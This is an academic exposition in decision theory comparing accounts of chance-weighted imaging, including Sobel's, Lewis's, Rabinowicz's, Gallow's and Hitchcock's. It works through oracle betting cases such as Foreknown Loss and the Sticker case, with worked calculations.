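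Sobel's basic notion was a tendency, which Rabinowicz explains as the conditional chance, at one world, that another world would come about if the agent performed the act. Rabinowicz objected to Lewis that a full list of tendencies contains more information than a dependency hypothesis, because it covers matters the agent doesn't care about. Lewis replied that he could have used fuller hypotheses throughout without changing any utilities. A greater difference is that Sobel's original theory left open whether tendencies are centred, so it yields the present view only if one adds that they are not.

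Joyce allows for cases where an act would not produce any definite chance. Suppose you give credence 0.5 to worlds where an act would give success a chance of 0.6, and 0.5 to worlds where the chance of success would be indeterminate. Joyce then requires only that the probability of success, supposing the act, lie between 0.3 and 0.8. These limits come from treating the indeterminate worlds as certain failures (0.3) or certain successes (0.8).

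### Why these chances are attractive

Rabinowicz describes a bet in which you pay 1 unit for a chance of winning 5 on a fair coin, which nobody will toss unless you bet. The bet is worth 1/2 × 4 − 1/2 × 1, or 1.5. If you take it and lose, you are 1 unit poorer, but your chance of winning was still 1/2 when you chose. On the present view, the bet was therefore worth 1.5, as it would have been if you had declined it.

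The general principle is that if the chance of Y given X is k, it would still be k whether or not X were true. Rabinowicz finds this very reasonable for ordinary chances but thinks decision theory needs a different kind. Lewis thought it absurd that an act might lead, by chance, to either of two worlds with different chances given that same act.

This stability is useful in deliberation. If the value of betting depended on whether you bet, you might have to predict your own choice before you could evaluate your options. The view also avoids judging choices by hindsight. We don't usually think that someone who insured her house chose badly just because it never burned down.

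But we excuse her because she could not have known there would be no fire. If she had been sure of that beforehand, the premium would have been a waste, even if the chance of a fire was considerable. An oracle gives people this kind of knowledge before they choose, so the argument from hindsight is weakest in cases with an oracle, which are also the cases where it would matter most.

### Skyrms's Thesis

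Suppose you decide not to enter a lottery with 100 tickets. It seems you should be 1% confident that you would have won if you had bought a ticket, which was the chance, just before you decided, of winning given that you bought one. If you do not know the chance, you average the possible chances, weighting each by your credence in it. In an example from *Counterfactual Probability* (Schultheis 2023), you are evenly divided over whether a coin's chance of heads was 30% or 60%. Your credence that it would have landed heads if someone had tossed it should be 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 45%.

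Skyrms's Thesis generalises these answers. Your credence in a counterfactual should equal your expectation of the earlier chance of its consequent given its antecedent:

C(A □→ B) = Σ_x x · C(Ch_t(B | A) = x).

Taking the expected conditional chance differs from conditioning. Fusco, in *Decision and Tenable Conditionals*, describes two coins with the same heavy bias. Either each has a 0.9 chance of landing heads or each has a 0.1 chance, and you think these equally likely. Learning that coin A had landed heads would give you evidence about the bias and raise your credence that coin B lands heads to 0.82. But whichever way the coins are biased, B's chance of heads is the same whether or not A lands heads. The expected chance that B lands heads given that A does is therefore 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.5. By Skyrms's Thesis, that is also how confident you should be that B would land heads if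 A did.

We get this view's rule for bets by replacing the credences in counterfactuals in Gibbard and Harper's formula with these expected chances. This rule requires no definite fact about whether you would have won. Skyrms later played down the contrast between this view and theories that select a world for each act. In *The core theory of subjunctive conditionals* (Skyrms 2013), he compares the two approaches in a simple setting and concludes that they are different ways of calculating the same quantity.

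Schultheis argues that the thesis cannot be right as it stands. Suppose it holds for every rational credence function, including those you would have after learning something new. Suppose also that you are unsure whether you would have won if you had bet. If you learned that you would have won, your credence in the counterfactual would be 1. Your expectation of the earlier chance would then have to be 1, which is possible only if you are certain that the chance was 1. By the same reasoning, if you learned that you would not have won, you would have to be certain that the chance was 0. So you must already be certain that the chance was either 1 or 0, and you could not think that the coin was fair.

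The argument resembles Foreknown Loss. Learning that you would have won gives you information about the result that doesn't come by way of the chance, much like a tip from an oracle. Skyrms's Thesis has no exception for such information.

Schultheis's replacement takes evidence into account. Lewis's Principal Principle, in the version she uses, tells you to consult the initial chance function, which gives the chances at the beginning of the world, and to adopt the probabilities it assigns conditional on all your evidence. This cannot work for counterfactuals without a change. You may be confident that a match would have lit if you had struck it, but your evidence includes the fact that you did not strike it, and the chance of its lighting given that you both struck it and did not is undefined. So you should use only the evidence that you hold fixed when you suppose that you struck it. With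 C₀ for a reasonable initial credence function, E for your evidence, E⁻ for the part you hold fixed, and π for the initial chance function, the new principle is

C₀(A □→ B | E and Ch = π) = π(B | A and E⁻).

She derives this from principles that have independent support. Suppose you did not buy the lottery ticket. Consider someone who knows only the initial chances and the evidence you hold fixed, which is everything you knew just before you decided.

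- By the Principal Principle, her credence that she will win given that she buys a ticket equals the initial chance of winning given the purchase and her evidence.
- By a restricted form of a thesis of Stalnaker's, this conditional credence is also her credence in "if I buy a ticket, I will win".
- On Schultheis's account of conditionals, that sentence, said with her evidence, expresses the same proposition as your later "if I had bought a ticket, I would have won".
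- By a principle she calls Independence, the evidence you do not hold fixed makes no difference to how probable that proposition is. Your credence in the counterfactual should therefore match hers.

The earlier argument does not refute the principle because the meaning of a counterfactual now depends on what the speaker holds fixed. When you learn something new, the same words may come to express a different proposition.

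The derivation does not settle which evidence to hold fixed. For readers who want a definite account, Schultheis suggests Dorothy Edgington's, on which you hold fixed the history before the act and later facts causally independent of it. In Foreknown Loss these facts include the coin's landing tails, so your bet has no chance of winning. Independence gives the same result. Schultheis says that if some evidence would change a reasonable person's mind about what would have happened, you should have been holding it fixed, and the oracle's tip would plainly change such a person's mind about the bet. So Schultheis's defence of the link between counterfactuals and chance does not support betting against the oracle.

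### Which earlier time?

Skyrms's Thesis refers to the chance at a relevant past time but doesn't specify the time. Schultheis points out that the time need not be past. When you wonder whether you would make a five o'clock meeting if you caught the four o'clock train today, you use the present chance. Rabinowicz thinks we tacitly use the chance at the time when the supposed event would happen.

Dorr (2024) considers readings of a counterfactual that hold fixed only the laws and the history up to a specified time t, and connects them with conditional chances at t. He also recognises that people often hold more fixed, such as the outcome of a fair coin toss when someone who has just seen it land heads says, "If I had bet on heads, I would have won." Ordinary speech therefore allows the time-bound reading but does not require it.

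*The Branchpoint Proposal and the Role of Counterfactuals* (Fernandes 2024) makes the time at which you take the chances depend on the act. You go back to a time when the act was reasonably probable, and use the probability at that time of the outcome given the act. This may suit history and science, but it could give strange advice about Early Toss. Suppose you hate gambling so much that by the time you heard of the bet, there was almost no chance you would take it. If you had to go back to before the toss to find a time when your betting was reasonably probable, the coin would have an even chance of landing heads, although it already lies tails up under the cup.

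Using the chances from too early a time can give the wrong answer even without an oracle or witness. Suppose that a light will flash just before you choose, red or green with equal chance. Green will lead you to bet and, by a separate mechanism, make the coin land tails. Red will lead you to decline and make it land heads. Before the flash, the chance of heads given that you bet is 0. But your bet has no influence on the coin, so if you bet regardless of the light, the chance of heads would be 1/2. Santorio (2025), in *Probabilities of Counterfactuals Are Counterfactual Probabilities*, objects to treating conditional chances as if they were the chances that would hold under a supposition. His replacement for Skyrms's Thesis uses the chance of the consequent under the counterfactual supposition of the antecedent. Using the chances after the flash, when its colour is settled, could also avoid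 the problem in this example.

The moment of choice is a reasonable compromise for decision theory. It is late enough for a coin already tossed and hidden under a cup to count as settled, and early enough to leave out anything that happens after you act. But which moment we use matters only because chances change over time, and they change whenever a chance event takes place, whether or not your act influences it.

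### The late toss and the early toss

In Foreknown Loss, the chance of heads when you choose is 1/2 at every world, and betting does not change it. Half the probability of each world (HB, HN, TB and TN) therefore goes to HB, where you gain $100, and half to TB, where you lose $50, so betting is worth $25 at each world. In Early Toss, the chance of heads is already 1 or 0 when you choose, so the value of betting depends on how the coin landed.

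| Worlds | Chance of heads, late toss | Value of betting, late toss | Chance of heads, early toss | Value of betting, early toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HB and HN | 1/2 | +$25 | 1 | +$100 |
| TB and TN | 1/2 | +$25 | 0 | −$50 |

Before any news arrives, you give heads and tails equal credence, so either bet is worth $25. Once you are sure of tails, the bet on the early toss is worth −$50. But the bet on the late toss is still worth $25, and since declining is worth $0, you should take it. The oracle's reliability doesn't affect the value of the late bet. If you thought the witness's report or the oracle's tip only 90% likely to be true, the early bet would be worth 0.1 × $100 − 0.9 × $50, or −$35, and the late bet would still be worth $25.

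In this case, changing only the order changes the advice. Gallow and Spencer both consider the advice to take the late bet terrible, because you know that you would lose money and that this doesn't depend on whether you bet.

The difference also affects what the news is worth. If you expect to hear what the witness saw, you can plan to bet only if she saw heads, which has an expected gain of 0.5 × $100, or $50. Betting without her report is worth $25, so it is reasonable to pay up to $25 to hear it. In the late case, someone who follows the present view will bet no matter what the oracle tells her, so she should pay nothing for the tip. She should also pay up to $25 for permission to bet, and would then expect to end up $75 poorer.

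A defender could say that the chance measures how far the future is still open, and that an agent should act on what is open to her. But the result of the toss is not open to her, since she cannot affect it.

### Could the oracle have changed the chance?

Gallow notes that the bad advice depends on two assumptions. One is that the probability an outcome would have if you performed the act is its chance given the act. The other is that the chance of heads is still 1/2 after the oracle has spoken. Spencer keeps the first and rejects the second. He thinks that if you know from the oracle that the coin will land tails, its chance of landing heads is 0, so the late bet is worth −$50, just like the early one. Hall and Meacham agree that you should no longer think the chance of heads is 1/2.

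A serious argument for this position starts from the version of chance theory that Schultheis takes from Hall, in which the chance of an event at a given time is its initial chance conditional on the whole history up to that time. The oracle speaks before you choose, so her report is part of that history. If the initial chances make her reports about later tosses as reliable as they actually are, the chance of tails given that history is close to 1.

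The version of the Principal Principle that Schultheis uses strengthens the argument. If all your evidence concerns history up to the moment of choice, your credence in tails must equal your expectation of the present chance of tails. You could not be nearly certain of tails while certain that its chance is 1/2. A variant of Skyrms's Thesis in *Probabilities of Counterfactuals* (Bradley 2021) seems to have a similar result. It replaces chances with the conditional credences of an expert who at each time is as fully informed as anyone could be at that time. If an oracle's news can arrive before the toss, such an expert would presumably have it.

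Gallow can resist by keeping Lewis's exception for inadmissible evidence, which covers the oracle's report. He can also say that your evidence includes the landing itself, which is not part of the history before your choice. It seems odd that a coin would stop being fair because someone has truthfully reported how it will land, when the toss caused her report and the report had no effect on the coin.

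Even if Spencer is right about chance, his defence does not cover every agent who needs advice. The theory uses the agent's beliefs about chance, and an agent who agrees with Gallow will be sure both that the chance of heads is 1/2 and that the coin will land tails. According to the theory, she should bet. Rabinowicz describes a more ordinary agent with the same combination of beliefs, who is certain that an outcome has an even chance but has a hunch that it will happen. Spencer could call these agents irrational, but Lewis wanted decision theory to apply, as far as possible, to imperfectly rational agents too, so a causal theorist who follows Lewis should have advice for them.

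Gallow himself rejects the first assumption, based on an example that involves no oracle. If you decline a bet on heads and the coin then lands heads, it seems certain that you would have won if you had taken the bet, although your chance of winning when you chose was only 1/2. Changing what we say about chance in cases of foreknowledge does not affect this example.

### Two readings of Lewis

Gallow takes Lewis to weight worlds, in effect, by their chances given the act, which would commit Lewis to taking the late bet. But Lewis's written formula uses C(w | A K_v), the agent's credence in a world given the act and the dependency hypothesis that holds at v. Suppose you are certain of a hypothesis K on which betting would give you an even chance of winning. After the tip, you give HB no credence, so your credence in TB given K and the bet is 1. On Lewis's formula, the bet is then worth −$50,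 so you should refuse it. Rabinowicz finds the same contrast in Lewis's armour puzzle, where the news of survival affects the formula's result but not the uncentred chances.

Lewis endorsed neither result, because he set cases of foreknowledge aside. Rabinowicz had earlier written that Lewis's and Sobel's theories might conflict over what to do in those cases, but after Lewis's letter he conceded that Lewis's theory was not meant to cover them.

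Following the written formula would not always make the twins come out alike. Suppose the oracle instead tells you that you will bet if and only if the coin lands tails, and your act credence is 0.4. Your credence in tails is then also 0.4. You still accept the single hypothesis K, and given that you bet you are nearly certain of tails, so the formula values the bet at about −$50. Now suppose you get the same information in Early Toss, from someone who has seen the coin and can predict your choice. There are now two dependency hypotheses, one for each way the coin may be lying, and the bet is worth about 0.6 × $100 − 0.4 × $50, or $40. (You must leave a little credence for error, or some of the conditional credences are undefined.)

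In the late case, the formula treats your bet as bad news about a coin that the bet does not influence. Causal theorists reject this kind of reasoning in No Difference. Including how the coin will land in the dependency hypotheses fixes the problem. This requires giving up Lewis's subsidiary thesis, but not his main one. It also fits Skyrms's wording, taken literally, because how the coin lands is a factor outside your influence that matters to the outcome. The late bet is then worth −$50 after the original tip and about $40 after the new one, as in Early Toss.

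## The view that corrects those chances by what actually happens

Suppose you bet on a fair coin and lose. You had an even chance of winning when you chose, but there is also a plain fact about what the bet led to, since you made it and it cost you money. Someone who values acts only by their chances at the moment of choice ignores this fact. A natural correction is to use the actual outcome in worlds where the agent performs the act, which is what strong centring requires. If you do A at world w, then

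would_A(w)(w) = 1.

Strong centring does not require every act to have a definite outcome. Rabinowicz compares it with two other conditions. Weak centring requires only that a world where you do A keep some of its probability when we suppose A. Full determinacy requires every world, including those where you do something else, to send all its probability to a single world. Together they imply strong centring, because a world that keeps some of its probability and sends all of it to a single world must keep all of it. But strong centring does not imply full determinacy, because it places no condition on worlds where you do not do A, and we may still need chances in those worlds.

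Sobel combined actual outcomes with chances in a two-part rule. In worlds where the agent performs the act, the centred chance of an outcome is 1 if the outcome happens and 0 if it does not. In all other worlds, the centred chance is the ordinary chance of the outcome given the act.

### Advice that depends on your prediction

In Foreknown Loss, the two-part rule makes the bet worth $100 at HB and −$50 at TB, where you actually bet. You decline at HN and TN, so the rule uses the ordinary chance of 1/2 there, and the bet is worth $25 at each.

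Let c be your act credence, and suppose your inclination to bet is no evidence about the coin. Before the oracle speaks, HB and TB are equally probable. The average of $100 and −$50 is $25, the same as the bet is worth at HN and TN, so its expected value is $25 whatever c is. The tip then rules out HB and HN. It leaves a credence of c in TB and 1 − c in TN, so the value of betting becomes

c × (−$50) + (1 − c) × $25 = $25 − $75c.

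Declining is worth $0, and the two acts are equally good when c is 1/3. If your act credence is 0.4, the bet is worth −$5 and you should decline, but if it is 0.2, the bet is worth $10 and you should take it. Gallow points out that you cannot reach a settled decision by following this advice. Suppose you start out fairly sure that you will bet. You work out that you should decline, and as you become more confident that you will decline, your act credence drops below 1/3. By the same calculation, you should then bet.

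Causal decision theory also gives shifting advice in some other cases. Gallow thinks there is usually something right about that advice, because whichever option you settle on, you should expect the other to have been better. He thinks this case is different, because when you decline, you know that the coin will land tails and that betting would have lost you money. The mistake is in the $25 value that the two-part rule gives the bet at TN. The coin is tossed in that world and lands tails, but the rule values the bet as if nobody could know how it would land.

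### Sobel's doubt and Lewis's refusal

Sobel first considered strong centring in a 1978 book manuscript, which he revised in 1980. He found weak centring very plausible and full determinacy highly implausible, but he would not commit himself on strong centring. Rabinowicz explains that strong centring is attractive because, if a supposition is true, there is always a fact about what will happen, whereas if it is false, we can often say only what could have happened. Sobel worried that strong centring treats true and false suppositions differently. He was inclined to think that only "even-handed" positions were reasonable, though he let his theory accommodate the others.

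Foreknown Loss supports his worry. The coin lands tails in both TB and TN, and your bet has no influence on it, but the bet is worth −$50 in TB and $25 in TN under the two-part rule. We could treat the two worlds alike by using the ordinary chance in both, which makes the bet worth $25 in each, or by using the coin's actual landing in both, which makes it worth −$50 in each. Both options are even-handed, so we would need another reason to choose between them.

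In February 1982 Sobel wrote to Rabinowicz that he had changed his mind and now thought the chances that matter to a decision should be strongly centred, although weak centring was right for the theory of chance. If Rabinowicz remembers correctly, Sobel later gave this idea up.

Lewis accepts a form of strong centring for counterfactuals, but only weak centring for the chances he uses to calculate utility. In his letter of the same year, he imagines a fair coin that someone will soon toss and that will fall heads. He accepts that the coin would fall heads if someone tossed it, because that is what will happen. But he denies that its chance of falling heads is therefore 100%. The chance is 50%, as for any fair coin. This meant giving up Sobel's account of counterfactuals, on which "if A were done, O would result" is true exactly when the chance of O given A is 1.

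Gallow finds it unclear why Lewis rejects strong centring in decision theory. Lewis's letter gives the reason that ordinary talk of chance is not strongly centred. But that reason concerns the word "chance", and an agent who wants to know what betting would get her need not care which quantity is called "chance". Rabinowicz replied to Lewis along these lines, suggesting that we evaluate acts by "practical" chances and that these are strongly centred even though ordinary chances are not.

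### Judging an act by its result

His argument for practical chances starts from act-utilitarianism, the view that an act is wrong if some alternative would have had better consequences. Suppose an agent accepts a bet on heads at five to one and loses. An act-utilitarian who takes account of all the facts will say that he acted wrongly, because he lost, however good the odds were. Now suppose an act's utility is the sum of the values of its possible consequences, each weighted by its chance. If the weight on winning were above zero, a large enough prize would have made the bet right. So the weight on winning must be zero, even though the coin was fair.

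Rabinowicz then extends the point to decision theory. Expected utility is the agent's expectation of an act's utility, so if that utility depends on centred chances, her expectation of it should too.

The argument does not require us to blame the bettor, though many people will reject its starting point because they think he chose well and was unlucky. On the centred view, the actual utility of his bet was negative, but its expected utility, which should have guided his choice, may still have been positive. The centred view can therefore allow that a sensible choice turned out badly, while the uncentred view's account of an act's utility does not include the judgement that it turned out badly.

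### A conflict with Lewis's reduction

Lewis (1981) thought that causal decision theorists differed mainly in "matters of emphasis and formulation", and he tried to show that Sobel's theory came to the same thing as his own. For each world v, let S_v be the set of worlds that have the same tendencies as v for every available act. Lewis proposed that these tendencies are equal to the agent's conditional credences:

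would_A(v)(w) = C(w | A S_v).

Rabinowicz proved that this is inconsistent with strong centring unless every chance is 1 or 0. Suppose that strong centring holds. S_v must contain at least one world, u, where the agent does A, because otherwise the conditional credence in Lewis's formula is undefined. By strong centring, would_A(u)(u) = 1. Since u and v have the same tendencies, would_A(v)(u) = 1 as well. The probabilities add up to 1, so would_A(v) gives every other world probability 0.

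The conflict arises in Foreknown Loss. On the two-part rule, HN divides its probability equally between HB and TB when we suppose the bet, but any world where you bet keeps all its probability. So no world where you bet has the same tendencies as HN, and Lewis's formula has no worlds to condition on. We can remove the difficulty by adding to the hypotheses how the coin will land, but only because the bet then has a definite outcome in every world.

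Lewis answered that he had never accepted strong centring for chances. Rabinowicz thinks this does not solve the problem. It may be reasonable to hold that chances are strongly centred but not all 1 or 0, and Lewis's reduction would make that position incoherent, which looks like a reason to reject the reduction. The theorem shows only that the position and the reduction conflict. Lewis could reject strong centring with little damage to his own theory, but he could not then claim to have captured everything Sobel's framework allows.

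Strong centring also implies that chances can themselves be a matter of chance, which Lewis thought absurd. If you decline a bet on a coin that nobody will toss unless you bet, betting might have led to a world where the centred chance of heads is 1, or to one where it is 0. Rabinowicz accepts this as what we should expect once chances depend on what actually happens.

### Coins that someone tosses anyway

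Rabinowicz shared Sobel's preference for centred chances, but he thought the two-part rule was wrong about worlds where the agent does not perform the act. Suppose you decline a bet on heads, then someone tosses the coin anyway and it lands heads. Rabinowicz says that if the toss is wholly independent of your betting, the centred chance of heads given that you bet should be 1. The two-part rule makes it 1/2, because you did not bet.

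It would be easy to patch the rule so that such chances are always 1 or 0, but another of his examples shows that this would be a mistake. There are two coins. The fair coin has a 1/2 chance of heads, and the biased coin has a 1/3 chance. You win if both coins land the same way. Someone will toss the fair coin whatever you do, but the biased coin only if you bet. The ordinary chance of winning if you bet is

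1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/2,

where the first product is the chance of two heads and the second is the chance of two tails. You decline, and the fair coin falls heads. If you had bet, you would have won only if the biased coin had also fallen heads, so the centred chance of winning is 1/3. If the fair coin had fallen tails, it would have been 2/3.

The theories also value the bet differently in this example when there is an oracle. Suppose the bet costs $50 and pays $150, as in Foreknown Loss, and the oracle tells you that the fair coin will fall heads. On ordinary chances alone, the bet is still worth $25. Given the oracle's news, however, you would win $100 with probability 1/3 and lose $50 with probability 2/3, so you can expect to break even. Rabinowicz's approach therefore values the bet at $0, whatever your credence c that you will bet. On the two-part rule, the bet is worth $0 in expectation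 if you make it and $25 if you do not, so its overall value is $25 × (1 − c). The rule therefore favours betting unless you are certain that you will bet, because the news about the fair coin affects the bet's value only in worlds where you bet.

### Chance at the end of time

The main idea of Rabinowicz's own account is that, in a world where you do A, the centred chance of an outcome is 1 if the outcome happens and 0 if it does not. In a world where you do not do A, it is the ordinary chance of the outcome given A and everything that happens independently of whether you do A.

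To make this more precise, he uses the fact that chances change with time. Following a suggestion by the philosopher John Broome, he defines the centred chance as the value that the ordinary chance finally settles on:

would_A(v)(w) = lim Ch_{v,t}(w | A), as t goes to infinity.

Here Ch_{v,t}(w | A) is the chance, at time t in world v, that w would be the case if A were done or had been done.

He works through a bet on three tosses of a fair coin. You must bet before the tosses, which will happen whether or not you bet, and you win only if all three land heads. At the start, your chance of winning if you bet is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/8. The first toss lands heads, which raises the chance to 1/4, and the second lands heads, which raises it to 1/2. The third lands tails, and the chance falls to 0 and stays there. The centred chance of winning was therefore 0 all along, even if you declined the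 bet.

In the example with two coins, the chance of winning starts at 1/2. It drops to 1/3 when the fair coin lands heads and stays there, because nobody tosses the biased coin. In Foreknown Loss, the chance of heads given that you bet is 1/2 when you choose and 0 once the coin has landed tails. So the bet is worth −$50 at both TN and TB, and you should refuse it however likely you think you are to take it.

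The appeal to time helps less than it seems to, because the definition still relies on the judgement about independence in Rabinowicz's leading idea, although the formula mentions only times and chances. Once you have declined, the chance that you bet is 0, so we cannot calculate the chance of winning given the bet by dividing one chance by another. We have to ask what the chance of winning would have been if you had bet, and that requires deciding which parts of the later history to keep. By the end of the two-coin example, the fair coin has fallen heads and nobody has tossed the biased coin. If we kept both facts, the supposed bet would have no result. Rabinowicz keeps the first and drops the second. The reason is that only the biased coin's toss depends on your bet; it cannot be that one fact was settled earlier than the other.

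If the definition works, it restores the link between chances and counterfactuals that Lewis gave up. We can say that A □→ O is true when the centred chance of O given A is 1, and Rabinowicz thinks Lewis should have welcomed this. He also points out that centred chances agree with credences even when the agent has foreknowledge. After the tip, your credence in heads given that you bet is 0, although you expect the ordinary chance of heads to be 1/2. Your expectation of the centred chance, given that you bet, is also 0. This second advantage is small, because in a world where you bet, the centred chance of heads is 1 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so your expectation of it could not differ from your credence in heads.

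### Tosses that never land heads

The definition has a counterexample, which Rabinowicz credits to Staffan Angere. A fair coin is tossed infinitely many times. At the start, the chance that it will land heads at least once is 1. The chance is still 1 after any finite number of tails in a row, because infinitely many tosses remain. It is possible for the coin to land tails every time, and in that world the limit of these chances is 1. But the coin never lands heads there, so the centred chance of at least one heads ought to be 0.

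Rabinowicz shows that the definition still fails, for the same reason as Sobel's rule, if we use it only for worlds where the agent does not perform the act and stipulate 1 or 0 for the rest. Suppose you decline to predict whether the coin will ever land heads, and it never does. (He uses a prediction because he thinks nobody could bet on this.) Your prediction would not have influenced the tosses, so the centred chance of heads, given that you made it, should again be 0, but the limit is again 1. He says he does not know how to answer the objection.

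The example gives an agent no reason to distrust the values above, because any real bet pays out after some finite time, and by then the chance of winning has usually stopped changing. But it shows that the final value of the chance is not quite the right quantity for the theory, since the chance can stay at 1 for ever even though the outcome never happens. Rabinowicz admits that a precise definition is hard to give, but argues that we understand many useful philosophical concepts that we cannot define exactly.

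### Holding independent events fixed

Gallow avoids the limit by putting the idea of independence directly into the imaging function. He calls his principle Causal Independence. Suppose your choice has no causal influence on whether a proposition X is true. Then for every available act A and every world w,

would_A(w)(X) = 1 if X is true at w, and 0 if X is false at w,

where would_A(w)(X) is the total probability that w sends to worlds where X is true. He says that none of the earlier authors he discusses had considered such a constraint explicitly. That is a little hard on Rabinowicz, whose objection to Sobel depends on the same thought, but it is true that he did not state it as a separate principle.

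In Foreknown Loss, your bet has no influence on the coin. So when we suppose that you make the bet, all the probability from heads worlds must stay with heads worlds, and likewise for tails. Each row of this matrix shows where a world's probability goes.

| From | To HB | To HN | To TB | To TN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HB | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| HN | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TB | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| TN | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

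The bet is therefore worth $100 at both heads worlds and −$50 at both tails worlds. After the tip, your credences are c in TB and 1 − c in TN, so the bet's expected value is c × (−$50) + (1 − c) × (−$50) = −$50, whatever c is. If we suppose that you decline, the probability of the heads worlds moves to HN and that of the tails worlds moves to TN, and you get $0 either way.

| Rule | Value of betting at HB | At HN | At TB | At TN | After the tip |
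|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chance | $100 and −$50, equally weighted: $25 | $25 | $25 | $25 | $25 |
| Sobel's two-part rule | $100 | $25 | −$50 | $25 | $25 − $75c |
| Causal Independence | $100 | $100 | −$50 | −$50 | −$50 |

Rabinowicz's definition gives the same values as the last row. Under either account, the bet on the late toss is also worth the same as the bet on the early toss. If you think the news is only 90% likely to be true, both bets are worth −$35, and the oracle's tip and the witness's report are worth the same to you beforehand.

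Both accounts give these values, but Rabinowicz uses the chance of heads after the toss, when it has become 1 or 0, while Gallow leaves the chance at the moment of choice as it was. On Gallow's account, when we suppose that you bet, the coin still has an even chance of landing heads and still lands the way it actually does, because your choice influences neither. So he doesn't need to find a time at which the chances are the right ones. He also has no trouble with the infinite series of tosses. If the coin never lands heads and your prediction has no influence on the tosses, then the coin still would never have landed heads if you had made the prediction.

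The drawback is that we must already know what is causally independent of what, and accept that independent events would have turned out the same way if we had acted differently, which some philosophers deny.

### When the coin depends on the bet

Causal Independence places no condition on events that the act influences. In the earlier bet, you pay 1 unit for an even chance of winning 5, and nobody tosses the coin unless you bet. If you bet and lose, the coin's landing tails depends on your bet. Causal Independence therefore lets us value the bet at −1, because you lost, or at 1.5, because you had an even chance, whereas strong centring requires −1.

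Gallow accepts strong centring as a separate principle. For worlds where you do not do A, he gives a rule based on a causal Bayes net, which is a diagram of variables with arrows for direct causal influence, together with the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. World w sends probability only to worlds w* where you do A and where everything that is not causally downstream of the act has the same value as at w. The share that w* gets is

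would_A(w)(w*) = Π_D P(D_{w*} | direct causes of D at w*).

The product runs over the variables D downstream of the act, and D_{w*} is the value of D at w*. So we keep whatever the act does not influence and redraw everything else from its chances. In the two-coin example, we keep the fair coin's landing heads and redraw the biased coin, which gives Rabinowicz's answer of 1/3.

The two philosophers therefore agree about the bet that brings about its own toss. Betting is worth 4 if you bet and win, −1 if you bet and lose, and 1.5 if you decline. This is awkward for anyone who uses these utilities to judge which acts are right. If you bet and lose, you acted wrongly, since declining was worth 0. But if you had declined, betting would have been right. The view violates what Rabinowicz calls normative invariance, the principle that whether an act is right does not depend on whether the agent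 performs it. Erik Carlson, who first published the principle in 1995, defended it by considering someone who is still deliberating. She wants to decide by finding out what she ought to do. If the principle is false, she cannot find that out until she knows what she will do, and she will not know that until she has decided.

Rabinowicz finds this worrying but thinks we may be able to live with it. He is partly reassured that an act's expected utility never depends on what the agent actually does, though it sometimes depends on what she thinks she will do. In ordinary cases it doesn't depend on that either. If you have no news about the toss, you are equally likely to win or lose if you bet, so the bet is worth 1.5 however likely you think you are to take it. The dependence arises when you have foreknowledge of something your act influences, as he found in Lewis's armour case.

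The shifting advice that Causal Independence was meant to remove can return when the act influences an event only slightly. Change Foreknown Loss so that someone still tosses the coin whatever you do, but your betting raises the chance of heads from 0.5 to 0.5001. The coin is now causally downstream of your bet, so Causal Independence no longer requires us to keep how it lands. On Gallow's rule, we must draw it afresh in any world where you decline. At TN the bet is then worth 0.5001 × $100 − 0.4999 × $50, or about $25, instead of the −$50 it was worth before the change. After the tip, its expected value is about $25 − $75c.

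Rabinowicz's treatment of the armour case suggests he would face the same problem. Armour makes survival more likely, and he uses the ordinary chance of survival for whichever act the agent does not perform, even though she knows she will survive. If we treat the coin the same way, the chance of heads given the bet is 0.5001 at TN, and the bet is again worth about $25 there.

A more gradual answer follows if betting never turns heads into tails. The extra 0.0001 chance of heads must then come from cases where the coin would have landed tails if you had declined. These cases have probability 0.5, so if you decline and the coin lands tails, the probability that it would have landed heads if you had bet is 0.0001 / 0.5, or 0.0002. The bet is then worth −$49.97 at TN, about what one would expect from so slight an influence. This answer is compatible with both strong centring and Causal Independence,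 but it needs a further assumption, which the chances alone do not supply, about how the outcomes of betting and declining pair up.

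## The view that takes in the evidence after supposing the act

The proposals so far try to avoid the bad advice in Foreknown Loss by changing the imaging function. Hitchcock instead changes when the agent uses it, having her suppose the act before she takes in her evidence.

Write C₀ for her initial credences and E for everything she has learned. The usual causal rule, as Gallow states it, takes in E first:

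U(A) = Σ_v C₀(v | E) Σ_w would_A(v)(w) V(w).

In Gallow's reconstruction, Hitchcock starts by imaging C₀ on the act, which gives each world w the probability

C_A(w) = Σ_v C₀(v) would_A(v)(w).

He then conditions these probabilities on the evidence and takes the average value:

H(A) = Σ_w C_A(w | E) V(w).

The two rules usually agree. They give the same probabilities when the act has no influence on whether E is true and the imaging function respects this by never moving probability into or out of the E-worlds. If you learn E first, the probability of a world w where E is true is the sum of C₀(v) would_A(v)(w) over the worlds v where E is true, divided by C₀(E). If you suppose the act first, the sum runs over all worlds and you divide by C_A(E). The extra terms are all zero, because no probability moves to w from worlds where E is false, and C_A(E) equals C₀(E), because no probability has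 entered or left the E-worlds.

If E concerns something causally downstream of the act, probability can cross that boundary, and the order starts to matter.

### A sticker on one of two gifts

Gallow shows this with a case he calls Sticker, whose structure he takes from an unpublished paper by J. T. Roberts. It is Christmas Eve, and there is a gift under the tree for you and another for your sister. One contains a toy and the other a lump of coal, but you don't know which is which. You are about to put a decorative sticker on one of them. The sticker has no effect on what is inside or on who opens what. Then an oracle tells you that the gift you mark will turn out to hold the toy. Getting the toy is worth 1 to you and getting the coal 0, and you do not care where the sticker goes.

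Before the news, you give credence 1/4 to each combination of what Santa gave you and whose gift you mark. The news leaves two of them, one where you have the toy and mark your own gift, and one where you have the coal and mark your sister's. Since the sticker cannot change what is in the gifts, imaging moves probability only between worlds where Santa gave you the same thing.

| Procedure | Toy, mark yours | Toy, mark hers | Coal, mark yours | Coal, mark hers | Value |
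|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn the news, then suppose you mark yours | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Learn the news, then suppose you mark hers | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Suppose you mark yours, then learn the news | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Suppose you mark hers, then learn the news | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The usual rule ranks the two acts equally, because either way you would get whatever Santa has already given you. Hitchcock's rule assigns a value of 1 to marking your own gift and 0 to marking your sister's, so it requires you to mark your own.

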